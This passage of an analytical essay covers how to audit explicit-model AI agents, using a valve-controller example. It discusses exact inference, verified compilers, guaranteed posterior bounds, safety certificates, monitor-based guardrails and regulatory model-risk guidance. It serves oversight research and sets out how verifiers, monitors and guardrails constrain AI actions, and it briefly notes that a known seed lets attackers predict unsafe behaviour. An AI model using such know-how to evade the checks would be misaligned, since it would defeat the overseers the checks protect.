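*Guaranteed Bounds for Posterior Inference in Universal Probabilistic Programming* (Beutner, Ong and Zaiser, 2022) describes three languages designed to keep inference exact. SPPL translates a restricted class of programs into sum-product expressions, which work much like circuits. Dice exploits the structure of discrete programs and can do exact inference with hundreds of thousands of random variables. PSI uses symbolic algebra, and in the paper's tests it solved each of twelve small discrete programs in 0.14 seconds or less.

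*A Complete Axiomatisation of Equivalence for Discrete Probabilistic Programming* (2024) gives a complete set of equations for proving that two discrete probabilistic programs define the same distribution. An auditor of a discrete model could therefore read a clear version while the agent ran a faster one, with a proof that the two are equivalent.

Exact inference limits what these three languages can express. None of them allows unbounded recursion. A finite circuit with single-variable leaves can't exactly represent the earlier model of a hidden pressure and a noisy sensor, because no finite mixture of independent variables reproduces their joint normal distribution. Designers could divide the pressure into 100 ranges, which would at least move the approximation into the model, where an auditor can see it. Even some discrete models almost certainly have circuits too large to store, because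 exact inference is NP-hard.

Rewriting a model in a language that supports exact inference can also change its meaning. Beutner and colleagues found programs in PSI's own collection whose loops stop at a fixed depth. In one of them, the limit creates a spike at 10 in the posterior that the unlimited program doesn't have, so PSI's answer is exact only for the limited program.

When a model does fit, the model view is largely right under exact inference, because the posterior an auditor works out from the text is the one the agent uses, apart from rounding and software bugs. The auditor still has to trust the compiler that builds the circuit. If the agent plans several moves ahead, its planner can also search too few futures, even when every posterior is exact.

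### What a proof about an engine covers

A *proof assistant* is software for writing proofs as code, in which a small program called the kernel checks every step. *Statistical Theory in the Age of Machine-Assisted Mathematics* (2026) explains that the kernel certifies only that a conclusion follows from the stated hypotheses. The usefulness of such a proof for auditing an inference engine therefore depends heavily on what those hypotheses leave out.

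An early example is the compiler in *A Verified Compiler for Probability Density Functions* (Eberl, Hölzl and Nipkow, 2017), which turns programs in a small functional language into their density functions and was verified with the proof assistant Isabelle. In *Verified Density Compilation for a Probabilistic Programming Language*, Tassarotti and Tristan (2023) moved to Stan, a widely used language. They point out that Stan versions 2.10 to 2.13 had a bug that slightly biased the results of almost every program and went unnoticed for more than six months.

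Their compiler, ProbCompCert, translates part of Stan into C. They used the proof assistant Coq, since renamed Rocq, to verify three of its steps. One turns each `~` line into an addition to the program's running total, and another removes constants that don't affect the result. The third replaces a parameter that has limits with one that can take any value, which makes sampling easier.

That third step is easy to get wrong. Suppose a coin's bias $\mu$ must lie between 0 and 1. The engine can sample an unrestricted number $u$ and set $\mu = 1/(1+e^{-u})$, but the compiler has to multiply the density by $\mu(1-\mu)$ to account for the change of variable. With a uniform prior and data of one head and one tail, the exact probability that $\mu$ is below 0.1 is 2.8%, but without the correction the engine would converge to 10%.

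The theorem states that, for any data on which the original program is well defined, the compiled program gives each box-shaped region of parameter values the same probability as the original does. It doesn't cover the code that proposes new values or the loop that accepts them, so it guarantees the density that the sampler uses but not the samples. During the work, Tassarotti and Tristan found a mistake in the Stan manual, which treated two ways of writing an observation as always equivalent when they are so only under certain conditions.

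*Formally Verified Samplers from Probabilistic Programs with Loops and Conditioning* (Bagnall, Stewart and Banerjee, 2022) verifies the whole of Zar, a compiler that turns discrete probabilistic programs into samplers driven by fair random bits. For example, a sampler can produce "true" with probability 2/3 by returning "true" if the first bit is 0, returning "false" if the first two bits are 11, and starting again if they are 10. The paper proves that, with a suitable source of random bits, the proportion of samples in any set of outcomes converges to the exact posterior probability of that set.

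| | ProbCompCert | Zar |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Part of Stan | Discrete programs, including ones with unbounded loops |
| Theorem | Three compiler steps preserve the program's distribution | Sample proportions converge to the exact posterior |
| Finite running time | Not covered | Not covered |
| Floating-point arithmetic | Treated as exact | Avoided, because all probabilities are fractions |
| Parts still trusted | Coq, the parser, the proposal generator and the sampling loop | Coq, OCaml, the driver code and the random number generator |

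ProbCompCert's proof relies on axioms about arithmetic that Tassarotti and Tristan admit are false, such as that adding two floating-point numbers never causes a rounding error. The proof therefore can't rule out bugs caused by rounding. They confine the axioms to one module and use them only in the parts of the proof that need them.

Zar has no such problem, but it doesn't guarantee how long sampling will take. It uses rejection sampling, so conditioning on improbable observations slows it down. In a simulated race between a hare and a tortoise, a sample took 194 random bits on average without any observation, but 1,377 when the program conditioned on a race of at least 20 time steps. The theorem also wouldn't cover a fault like STRmix's repeated random seeds, because Zar's proof assumes good random bits.

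Even perfect samples may be too few. With 1,000 Zar samples per decision, the valve controller would still run the valve after 35% of silent readings.

More recent proofs mostly concern the mathematics of sampling, and a proof about an algorithm doesn't show that the program someone runs is correct. *Formalized Hopfield Networks and Boltzmann Machines* (2025) verifies a simple form of MCMC that redraws one variable at a time, and leaves Metropolis–Hastings and a general MCMC library to future work. An AI model formalized the results of *Metropolized backward sampling for conditional sequential Monte Carlo* (2026) in the proof assistant Lean. The statements it proved were faithful to the paper, but its proofs departed from the human ones in five steps, and the appendix lists claims that remain unformalized.

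Proofs about software are becoming easier to produce. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2026), a call for proposals from the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, verifying the 9,300 lines of the seL4 operating system kernel took about 27 person-years. The same document cites a 2025 benchmark in which language models wrote verified programs for 82% of specifications in the language Dafny and 27% in Lean. I expect AI to close gaps such as ProbCompCert's unverified sampling loop. But a proof can't show that an engine converges quickly on a model where it doesn't. With a full proof of the engine, an auditor would no longer need to check it for coding errors but would still need to examine its compute budget.

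### Checking the answer instead of the engine

Suppose the valve controller may run the valve only if its engine supplies two numbers: an upper bound $U$ on the weight of "fault" and a lower bound $L$ on the weight of "no fault". A separate checker confirms both, and then

$$P(\text{fault}) \le \frac{U}{U+L}.$$

The controller runs the valve if the upper bound on the fault probability is below 1 in 5,001, and otherwise holds. After one silent reading, the exact weights are 0.001 for "fault" and 0.9405 for the alternative, so no valid bounds can justify running the valve. An engine that reported a weight of zero for "fault" would fail the check. After two independent silent readings, the exact weights give a fault probability of 0.00011, and the controller can run the valve. But if the engine could show only that the weight of "fault" was at most 0.0002, twice the true figure, the upper bound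 on the fault probability would be 0.00022 and the controller would hold.

This is a third position between the model view and the pair view. With a checker in place, a bad engine can reduce production but can't cause an unsafe run, so the safety audit can leave the engine out. It examines the checker instead, and the rule for what to do when no answer passes. That rule is simple for the valve because holding is safe. An aircraft on a collision course has no equivalent safe default, since continuing straight ahead may be the worst option.

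The upper bound on a fault's weight matters most for safety, and it is harder to establish than a lower bound. An engine can establish a lower bound on a hypothesis's weight by producing some runs that support it. An upper bound has to account for every run, including those the engine never found. The valve-and-pump sampler could have produced runs in which the valve was faulty, but it could never have shown that the pump was sound.

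Beutner and colleagues compute both kinds of bound with their tool, GuBPI. Instead of drawing a random number, it splits the possible values into intervals and runs the program on each interval at once. Suppose a sensor's alarm rate could be anything from 0 to 1 with equal probability, and one alarm sounds. Each rate then has a weight equal to itself, and the exact probability that the rate exceeds 0.5 is 0.75. The method adds up the smallest and largest possible weights in each interval:

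| Intervals | Guaranteed range for the probability |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 to 1 |
| 4 | 0.625 to 0.875 |
| 100 | 0.745 to 0.755 |

For programs with unbounded loops, GuBPI follows the loop to a set depth and uses cruder bounds for everything beyond that depth. Beutner and colleagues prove that the bounds always contain the exact posterior and that, under mild conditions, finer intervals can make them as tight as desired.

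### The lost pedestrian

Their hardest example is a program about a pedestrian lost on a long road, somewhere between 0 and 3 km from home. The pedestrian repeatedly walks a random distance of up to 1 km in a random direction until reaching home. A step counter then shows a total of 1.1 km, with a standard error of 0.1 km, and the task is to infer the starting point. This is difficult because the number of steps has no limit and the program's expected running time is infinite.

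Two standard engines, importance sampling in the language Anglican and Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) in Pyro, gave clearly different answers. Importance sampling runs the program forward and weights each run by how well it fits the observation, while HMC is the family of MCMC methods that includes NUTS. GuBPI's bounds excluded Pyro's answer, which proves it wrong. The answer from importance sampling fell inside the bounds, though it could still be wrong.

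GuBPI took 84 minutes, while Pyro took about an hour to produce 10,000 samples from the wrong distribution. Simulation-based calibration was still inconclusive after 32 hours, and Beutner and colleagues estimate that a proper test would have taken more than 300.

GuBPI's speed advantage over calibration disappears as models grow. For a mixture model with one dimension, GuBPI exposed the error in 39 seconds, while calibration took an hour. With two dimensions, GuBPI took four hours and calibration an hour and a half. If a program drew ten numbers and the tool split each into 100 intervals, there would be $10^{20}$ combinations. An agent couldn't wait 84 minutes for each decision, and Beutner and colleagues see GuBPI mainly as a way to test inference engines on small programs.

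*Guaranteed Bounds on Posterior Distributions of Discrete Probabilistic Programs with Loops* (Zaiser, 2024) extends the approach to discrete programs whose variables have no upper limit. Following a loop through more repetitions improves the lower bounds, but an upper bound must account for all the remaining repetitions. The method finds an upper bound automatically by showing that the leftover probability shrinks at least geometrically. It doesn't work for every program, because some posteriors have no geometric bound.

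A guaranteed bound is also only as reliable as the software that computes it. On at least three queries, GuBPI's bounds contradicted those of an earlier tool, which were also presented as guaranteed. For one query, GuBPI's bounds on the probability were 0.0003 and 0.0004, while the earlier tool's were 0.55 and 0.57. A simulation with a million samples supported GuBPI's bounds. GuBPI doesn't attach a proof that a simpler program could check, so an auditor who relied on it would still have to trust a complex engine.

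### Certificates for an agent's actions

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes certifying an AI system's conduct instead of its posteriors. The framework combines a world model, a safety specification that defines acceptable outcomes, and a verifier. The verifier produces a certificate that the system meets the specification, relative to the world model.

The simplest kind of certificate for a system that involves chance is a function $V$ over its states. Take a tank whose pressure each minute rises one level with probability 1/3 and falls one level with probability 2/3. It shuts down safely at level 0 and bursts at level 10. Let $V(x) = 2^{x-10}$, so that $V$ equals 1 at the bursting point. From any level in between, the average value of $V$ one minute later is

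$$\tfrac13\cdot 2V(x) + \tfrac23\cdot\tfrac12 V(x) = V(x).$$

If $V$ is never negative and its average never rises, the probability of ever bursting is at most $V$'s starting value. From level 3, this bound is $2^{-7}$, or about 0.0078, and the exact probability is 0.0068. The checker only has to confirm nine one-minute averages, no matter how $V$ was found.

The certificate does not show that the model is true. If the pressure really rises with probability 0.4, the chance of bursting from level 3 is 0.042, more than five times the certified limit, even though every step of the proof is valid.

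The main practical objection is that such proofs may be infeasible for rich models. A model of a tank may have only eleven states, but a model of a city or an economy has too many to list, and even calculating the probability of harm in it may be an intractable inference problem. Ammann accepts part of this objection in *Safeguarded AI*, the May 2026 thesis of a British research program on such certificates, where she writes that a direct proof that a neural network keeps a power grid stable may not be tractable.

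Her reply is to train a second neural network to serve as $V$. AI does the difficult search, and a small trusted checker confirms the result. Developers also need to find only one controller with a valid certificate, rather than verify every possible controller. Or they can leave the main controller unverified and certify its combination with a monitor and a simpler backup.

These replies are strong for controllers with a precise physical model but weaker for a general agent, because the checker must confirm the condition in every state of the model, and a safe agent may not have a certificate simple enough to find. For an explicit-model agent, the states also include the engine's current belief, because the next action depends on it. A certificate must therefore either describe how the engine updates that belief or hold for every action the engine might choose.

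ARIA's *Funded projects* describes the certificates as showing that "a controller composed with a world model satisfies its specification". This description is closer to the pair view than to the model view, because the model alone has no behavior to certify. But when a certificate covers every action that a monitor lets through, the auditor can ignore the engine that proposes those actions.

### Bounding harm when the right theory is unknown

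A certificate relative to one world model is of limited use if that model may be wrong. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) consider an agent with many candidate theories of the world, each with a posterior probability. They seek an upper bound on the probability of harm under the true theory, which is unknown.

In simplified form, one of their arguments starts from the fact that evidence rarely counts heavily against the truth. Let $\tau^*$ be the true theory and $D_t$ the data up to time $t$. Then

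$$\Pr\big(P(\tau^*\mid D_t) \le \delta\,P(\tau^*)\ \text{at some time } t\big) \le \delta.$$

The reasoning is the same as for the tank. The prior probability of the true theory $\tau^*$ divided by its posterior starts at 1, is never negative and has an average that never rises, so it has at most a $\delta$ chance of ever reaching $1/\delta$. The posterior of $\tau^*$ therefore stays above $\delta P(\tau^*)$ with probability at least $1-\delta$. A cautious guardrail can use the highest probability of harm predicted by any theory whose posterior is above that threshold.

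For example, suppose the true theory has a prior of at least 0.1 and $\delta$ is 0.01. The guardrail must then check every theory with a posterior above 0.001. If a theory with a posterior of 0.002 gives an action a 30% chance of causing harm, and all the others give it 0.01%, the average risk is only 0.07%. But the guardrail uses the 30% figure and blocks the action. With probability at least 99%, the true risk never exceeds the guardrail's figure.

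This result protects against uncertainty about the model but not against errors in inference. It assumes that the true theory is among the candidates, that the designers know a lower limit on its prior, and that the guardrail has exact posteriors and can find the most alarming theory. If an inference engine reported 0.0005 for the alarming theory instead of 0.002, the guardrail would drop that theory from consideration and its figure would fall from 30% to 0.01%. Designers could compensate by lowering the threshold if they knew that the engine never understated a posterior by more than some factor. That would require a guarantee about the engine, and Bengio, Cohen and colleagues leave tractable estimation of the posteriors as an open problem.

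### Where the Safeguarded AI program stands

Safeguarded AI, which has £59 million from ARIA, is the largest public attempt to build certificates of this kind. Its original plan, from early 2024, was to show that advanced AI could be useful in physical systems under mathematical guarantees, and to build a consensus that powerful AI should operate only behind a verifying "gatekeeper". Ammann, who now directs the program, writes that timely international agreement on this has become less likely.

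The program canceled its machine learning strand in late 2025 and moved that strand's £18 million to tools for writing and checking proofs. David Dalrymple, the director at the time, explains in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that he expected general AI models to gain many of the necessary abilities soon anyway. The program also dropped a planned second round of projects on physical systems but allowed the first-round projects to finish.

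Its demonstrations now focus on cybersecurity. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* lists eight funded projects in this area, with aims ranging from containing AI agents to protecting code on Android devices. ARIA is still accepting proposals, according to Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA*, and the program ends in late 2027. Proof is easier in cybersecurity than for a valve with an uncertain fault rate, because the world model mostly describes how code runs on hardware. Success there would show that AI can make large proofs practical, but not that anyone can certify an agent that reasons under uncertainty about the physical world.

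Ammann expects that as proofs become easier to produce, trust will rest mainly on the specifications and assumptions, which people will still have to audit carefully. This is close to the model view, with a small checker added. But the cybersecurity call also funds an independent team to attack every finished system, because a specification may be incomplete, the threat model may omit real attacks, and the trusted software may fail in use.

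## What does each view require of a safety audit?

When no checker can vet each action before the agent takes it, an auditor has to examine the agent itself. The model view and the pair view then differ on which documents the auditor needs, which tests to run and what justifies repeating the audit.

### What an auditor of the model needs

On the model view, an auditor needs:

- the full text of the model, the utilities and the query, with the language's rules for `observe`
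- evidence for each prior and each mechanism, such as how often the alarm stays silent during a fault
- a check that the program defines a proper distribution, which means that its total weight is neither zero nor infinite
- exact or highly accurate answers to the safety questions
- a new audit whenever the model, the utilities or the query changes

Gathering the evidence will probably take the most effort. In its January 2026 draft guidance on Bayesian clinical trials, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) expects a company that builds a prior from earlier studies to describe each source, explain why it left others out and include evidence that casts doubt on its treatment. The company should also repeat the analysis with other reasonable priors.

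For the valve, repeating the analysis with different numbers shows which ones matter most. Let $m$ be the alarm's miss rate, the chance that it stays silent during a fault. After two independent silent readings, running the valve is worthwhile only if

$$\frac{0.01\,m^2}{0.99\times 0.95^2} < \frac{1}{5000},$$

so $m$ must be below about 0.134. The model's value is 0.1, so even a modest error would make the controller run the valve when it should hold.

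An auditor also has to know under what conditions the evidence applies. Zou (2026), in *What Today's "World Models" Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety*, argues that a safety case needs explicit assumptions, causal relationships, uncertainties and operating limits as well as accurate prediction. For example, if the manufacturer measured the miss rate in a heated test room, the model should include the room's temperature range, so that operators of a colder plant know the figure may not apply.

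The check for a proper distribution catches a different kind of mistake. Vehtari (2021), in *Illustration of simple problematic posteriors*, fits a curve for the probability of a "yes" to ten data points, with every "no" to the left of every "yes". Steeper curves fit better, and the program has no prior to limit the steepness. Its total weight is therefore infinite, so it has no posterior. Stan still returned an average slope of about $4 \times 10^{45}$, along with warnings.

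Stan's "pedantic mode" was only a proposal when Dutta and colleagues wrote about it. It now detects the missing priors from the program's text, but it can't detect faults that depend on the data. In another of Vehtari's examples, two parameters have the same effect because one column of the data never varies, and pedantic mode gives no warning.

The fourth item on the list can bring an inference engine back into the audit, because an auditor needs software to find the answers when the model is larger than the valve's. That software can be much slower than the agent's own engine, since the auditor may have weeks, but the audit's evidence depends partly on its accuracy.

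### What the pair view adds

An auditor who takes the pair view needs everything on that list, and also:

- the engine's code, version, settings, random seeds and compute budget
- a measure of how often engine error changes the agent's action, and how much this costs
- tests on rare readings, and on readings that someone has chosen to mislead the agent
- a new audit when the engine, the hardware or the budget changes

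According to the Stan manual, two runs give exactly the same results only if they use the same Stan version, interface, libraries, operating system, hardware, compiler settings, seed, starting values and data. Stan 2.35 changed the random number generator, so a seed from an older version no longer reproduces the same run.

Auditors can avoid repeating the full audit after every such change by making claims that hold across seeds, such as "after one silent reading, the controller runs the valve less than once in 1,000 times". An update that changes only the sequence of random numbers is like a new seed, so the claim still holds. Auditors can repeat a sample of the tests to check that nothing else has changed.

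Testing many seeds also guards against a lucky one. Vehtari describes a posterior with two well-separated peaks, where each of Stan's four chains is equally likely to end up in either. All four end up in the same peak, and so agree, in one run out of eight. (Vehtari's figure of 6% counts only one of the two peaks.)

The second item matters because testing the posterior alone can mislead. Suppose an engine draws 100 samples per decision, and the auditor requires its estimate of the fault probability to be within 0.01 of the exact value. After silence, the engine meets this standard 99.5% of the time, yet the controller wrongly runs the valve on 90% of these readings. After an alarm, the engine fails the standard about 80% of the time, but the controller almost always correctly holds.

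A better measure is the average loss per reading,

$$\sum_y P(y)\sum_a P(\text{controller chooses } a \mid y)\,\big[U(a^*\mid y)-U(a\mid y)\big],$$

where $a^*$ is the exact agent's choice and $U(a\mid y)$ is the exact expected utility of action $a$ after reading $y$. For the 100-sample engine, this is about $0.9415 \times 0.90 \times 4.31 \approx 3.65$, nearly all of it from silent readings.

### Two faulty controllers

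Two example valve controllers have different faults. The *low-sample controller* has a correct model, but its engine draws only 100 samples per decision. The *wrong-rate controller* has an exact engine, but its model gives the alarm a miss rate of 0.1 when the real rate is 0.4.

| | Low-sample controller | Wrong-rate controller |
|---|---|---|
| After one silent reading | Runs the valve 90% of the time, but should hold | Holds, correctly |
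| After two silent readings | Runs the valve 99% of the time, correctly | Always runs the valve, but should hold |
| Real expected utility of a wrong run | −4.31 | −7.94 |

The wrong-rate controller calculates a fault probability of 0.00011 after two silent readings, but the real probability is 0.0018. It would need five silent readings in a row to justify running the valve. It never runs the valve on a single silent reading, as the manufacturer promised, so an auditor who checked only that promise would approve it.

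An auditor could use four checks:

| Check | Low-sample controller | Wrong-rate controller |
|---|---|---|
| Work out the right actions from the model | Passes | Passes |
| Test the alarm on valves known to be faulty | Passes | Fails |
| Compare the controller's actions with the exact agent's | Fails | Passes |
| Run the controller in a simulation built from its own model | Fails | Passes |

Under the model view, the auditor runs the first two checks, rejecting the wrong-rate controller but approving the low-sample one. Because 0.1 is a plausible miss rate, the auditor cannot detect the error just by reading the model and has to ask for evidence, though not necessarily much. Suppose the manufacturer tests the alarm on 20 faulty valves, and the auditor rejects the model if the alarm stays silent for five or more. This test would catch a real miss rate of 0.4 about 95% of the time and wrongly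 reject a correct model about 4% of the time. Distinguishing a miss rate of 0.1 from one of 0.134 would take several hundred faulty valves.

The pair view includes all four checks, so a complete audit catches both faults. An incomplete audit could easily overlook the incorrect miss rate, because the engine tests don't involve a real valve and the simulator takes its miss rate from the model.

### What field data would add

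A log of readings and actions is enough to audit the low-sample controller. It would show the valve running after single silent readings, and the auditor wouldn't need to know which valves were faulty.

The wrong-rate controller's log would show it following its model perfectly, so the auditor would also need to know what happened to the valves. The model predicts one fault in about 8,900 runs after two silent readings, but the real figure is one in about 560. Over 1,000 such runs, there is a 53% chance of at least two faults, compared with 0.6% if the model were right. Two faults would therefore be strong evidence against the model, but they would already have cost 10,000 units. Testing 20 valves in advance would probably cost much less.

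Field data can also lead engineers to make the wrong repair. Suppose mechanics inspect only the valves that set off an alarm. In 10,000 readings, they would find about 60 faulty valves among 555 alarms, or 11%, when the model predicts 15%. The mismatch shows that something is wrong. An alarm that misses 40% of faults would explain it, but the mechanics would see almost the same record if the alarm missed only 10% of faults and the fault rate were 0.67% instead of 1%. Engineers who chose the second explanation would lower the prior, making the controller even more confident when it runs the valve.

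Telling the two explanations apart requires inspecting valves that stayed silent. Among 1,000 such valves, an inspector would expect to find about four faults if the miss rate is the problem, and fewer than one if the prior is the problem.

### What banking and drug regulators ask about computation

US bank regulators have dealt with similar questions for years. In 2011, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, issued *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (SR 11-7). It defined a model to include its inputs, the processing that produces estimates and the reports that present them. The regulators expected banks to validate all three.

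The guidance covered much of what the pair view requires. Developers had to explain their numerical approximations and the limits of those approximations. Banks had to check that the code was correct and record every change. The guidance also suggested comparing fast pricing models with more accurate ones that were too slow to run daily. Such a comparison would expose the low-sample controller, and the requirement to assess data quality could expose the wrong miss rate.

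The Federal Reserve and OCC also warned that a setting that looks cautious may not be if the underlying distribution is wrong. Suppose the designers of the wrong-rate controller make its threshold ten times stricter, so it runs the valve only if the fault probability is below 1 in 50,000. It would then wait for three silent readings before running the valve, but the real expected utility of running it would still be −2.77.

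In April 2026, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (SR 26-2) replaced the 2011 guidance. It still covers a model's design, the comparison of its outputs with real outcomes, and monitoring in use, but it omits the earlier passages on numerical approximations and correct code. A bank could follow it without examining an inference engine directly, and might discover a bad one only after enough outcomes had accumulated to reveal the problem.

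The new guidance is also weaker because supervisors won't criticize a bank merely for not following it. It excludes generative and agentic AI, so it may not apply to an explicit-model agent. According to the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the agencies planned to ask for information about how banks use AI, including agentic AI.

The FDA's draft is much more specific about computation. It stresses that a sampling algorithm must be reliable for the particular model, because MCMC can miss part of a posterior. For complex models, companies may need to show by simulation that the algorithm is reliable before they settle on the model. They should report the number of chains and iterations, the warm-up length, the convergence diagnostics, the software version, the code and the seeds.

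These requests cover most of the pair view's list, but a clinical trial's main analysis happens once, and reviewers can use the seed to reproduce it. An agent may run its engine thousands of times a day on new readings, so reviewers who reproduce one result learn little about the others.

The draft doesn't bind companies and may still change. RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists, reports that the industry group BIO asked for clearer expectations on simulations and software validation. The FDA's *Guidance for the Use of Bayesian Statistics in Medical Device Clinical Trials* (2010) is a separate, final document.

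### Do auditors need a theory of the whole system?

Worden (2026), in *AI and World Models*, argues that nobody can certify an AI system without a tractable theory of the whole system, including its world model. He means a description simple enough to predict what the system will do in untested cases. His example is a program that multiplies numbers by looking up the answers in an enormous table of unknown origin. If it passes 120 tests, he says, we know only that those 120 answers are right. We trust a pocket calculator because we have a simple theory of how it works, and testing supports that theory.

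This argument is slightly too strong. If the 120 tests were a random sample, passing all of them would show with 95% confidence that less than 2.5% of the table is wrong. But a 2.5% error rate would be far too high for many safety-critical systems, especially those facing opponents like KataGo's.

The low-sample controller meets Worden's requirement. If the exact fault probability is $p$, it runs the valve with probability $(1-p)^{100}$, and this simple theory is enough to show that it is unsafe. The wrong-rate controller also has a simple theory, but that theory contains a false number that only tests on real valves would reveal. A tractable theory therefore makes both audits easier, but it doesn't replace the evidence that each requires.

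Worden objects to the neural inference machine in the Scientist AI proposal because nobody could prove general results about it. He thinks the difficulty may be manageable, since ordinary software can check a Bayesian inference more easily than it can produce one. He suggests checking by random sampling, which becomes predictably more accurate with more computation. But accuracy improves slowly for rare events. Estimating the valve's fault probability after silence to within about 10% takes roughly 94,000 independent samples, and an event a thousand times rarer would take about 94 million.

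Neumann and Singh reach a similar position in *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects*, which studies language-model systems. They argue that most audits examine either a single component or the finished application. A component audit can miss behavior that appears only when components are combined, and an application audit may detect a problem without finding its cause.

In one of their examples, an employee tells a workplace support chatbot that they feel overwhelmed. One component retrieves the employee's recent messages about deadlines, another classifies the situation as a mental health crisis, and a language model responds as if to a crisis. A remark about temporary stress leads to a formal report, although no single component made that decision.

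Neumann and Singh's example is hypothetical, and they don't measure how often such effects occur, but their point about divided control also applies to explicit-model agents. One company may write the valve model, another may supply the engine, and the plant's operator may choose the computer. If the operator reduces the number of samples to save money, the company that wrote the model may never find out.

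### How often, by whom and with what access?

The pair view requires more frequent audits because it has more reasons to repeat them:

| Change | Model view | Pair view |
|---|---|---|
| New prior, utilities or query | New audit | New audit |
| Plant conditions outside the model's stated limits | New audit | New audit |
| Fewer samples per decision | None | New audit |
| New engine version | None | New audit |
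| New processor or compiler | None | Repeat the decision tests, then a full audit if the results differ |

The 2011 banking guidance also called for a review at least once a year, even if nothing had changed. The Federal Reserve now lets each bank decide when to do one.

The time needed to repeat the tests depends on the agent's speed. The valve controller could make the about 3,000 decisions needed to detect a one-in-1,000 mistake in almost no time. CASSANDRA, the business agent, takes about an hour for each action, so it would need about 125 days on one machine.

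Agents that write their own models are harder to audit under either view. Wong and colleagues' system writes a new program for every story, so each story would require a new audit. Automatic checkers such as SafeStan can enforce a few structural rules each time, but they can't determine whether a newly written prior is true.

The two audits also require different skills and access. An engineer who knows valves and a statistician could together examine the model. Auditing the model with its inference engine also requires a specialist in numerical software and access to the deployed system. The Federal Reserve and OCC wanted validators who had not developed or used the model and had no stake in the result. Where developers did some of the validation, an independent reviewer had to examine their work. That arrangement would suit inference engines, because the people who understand an engine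 best often work for its supplier.

Companies may resist disclosure on either view. The model may be a company's most valuable asset, and its utilities can be embarrassing or create legal risk, since the penalty of 5,000 shows how the manufacturer weighs an accident against production. Permission to run the engine may be more useful than permission to read its code. Three silent readings would be enough to catch the low-sample controller 99.9% of the time. Similarly, when outside suppliers kept their code secret, the 2011 guidance told banks to rely more on varying the inputs and comparing the results with those of other models.

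Neumann and Singh warn that publishing a system's safety instructions could help attackers get around them. Someone who knew an inference engine's code, settings and seed could likewise work out in advance which silent readings would make the controller run the valve. The auditor needs the test seeds to reproduce the results, but the deployed controller can use new, secret ones.
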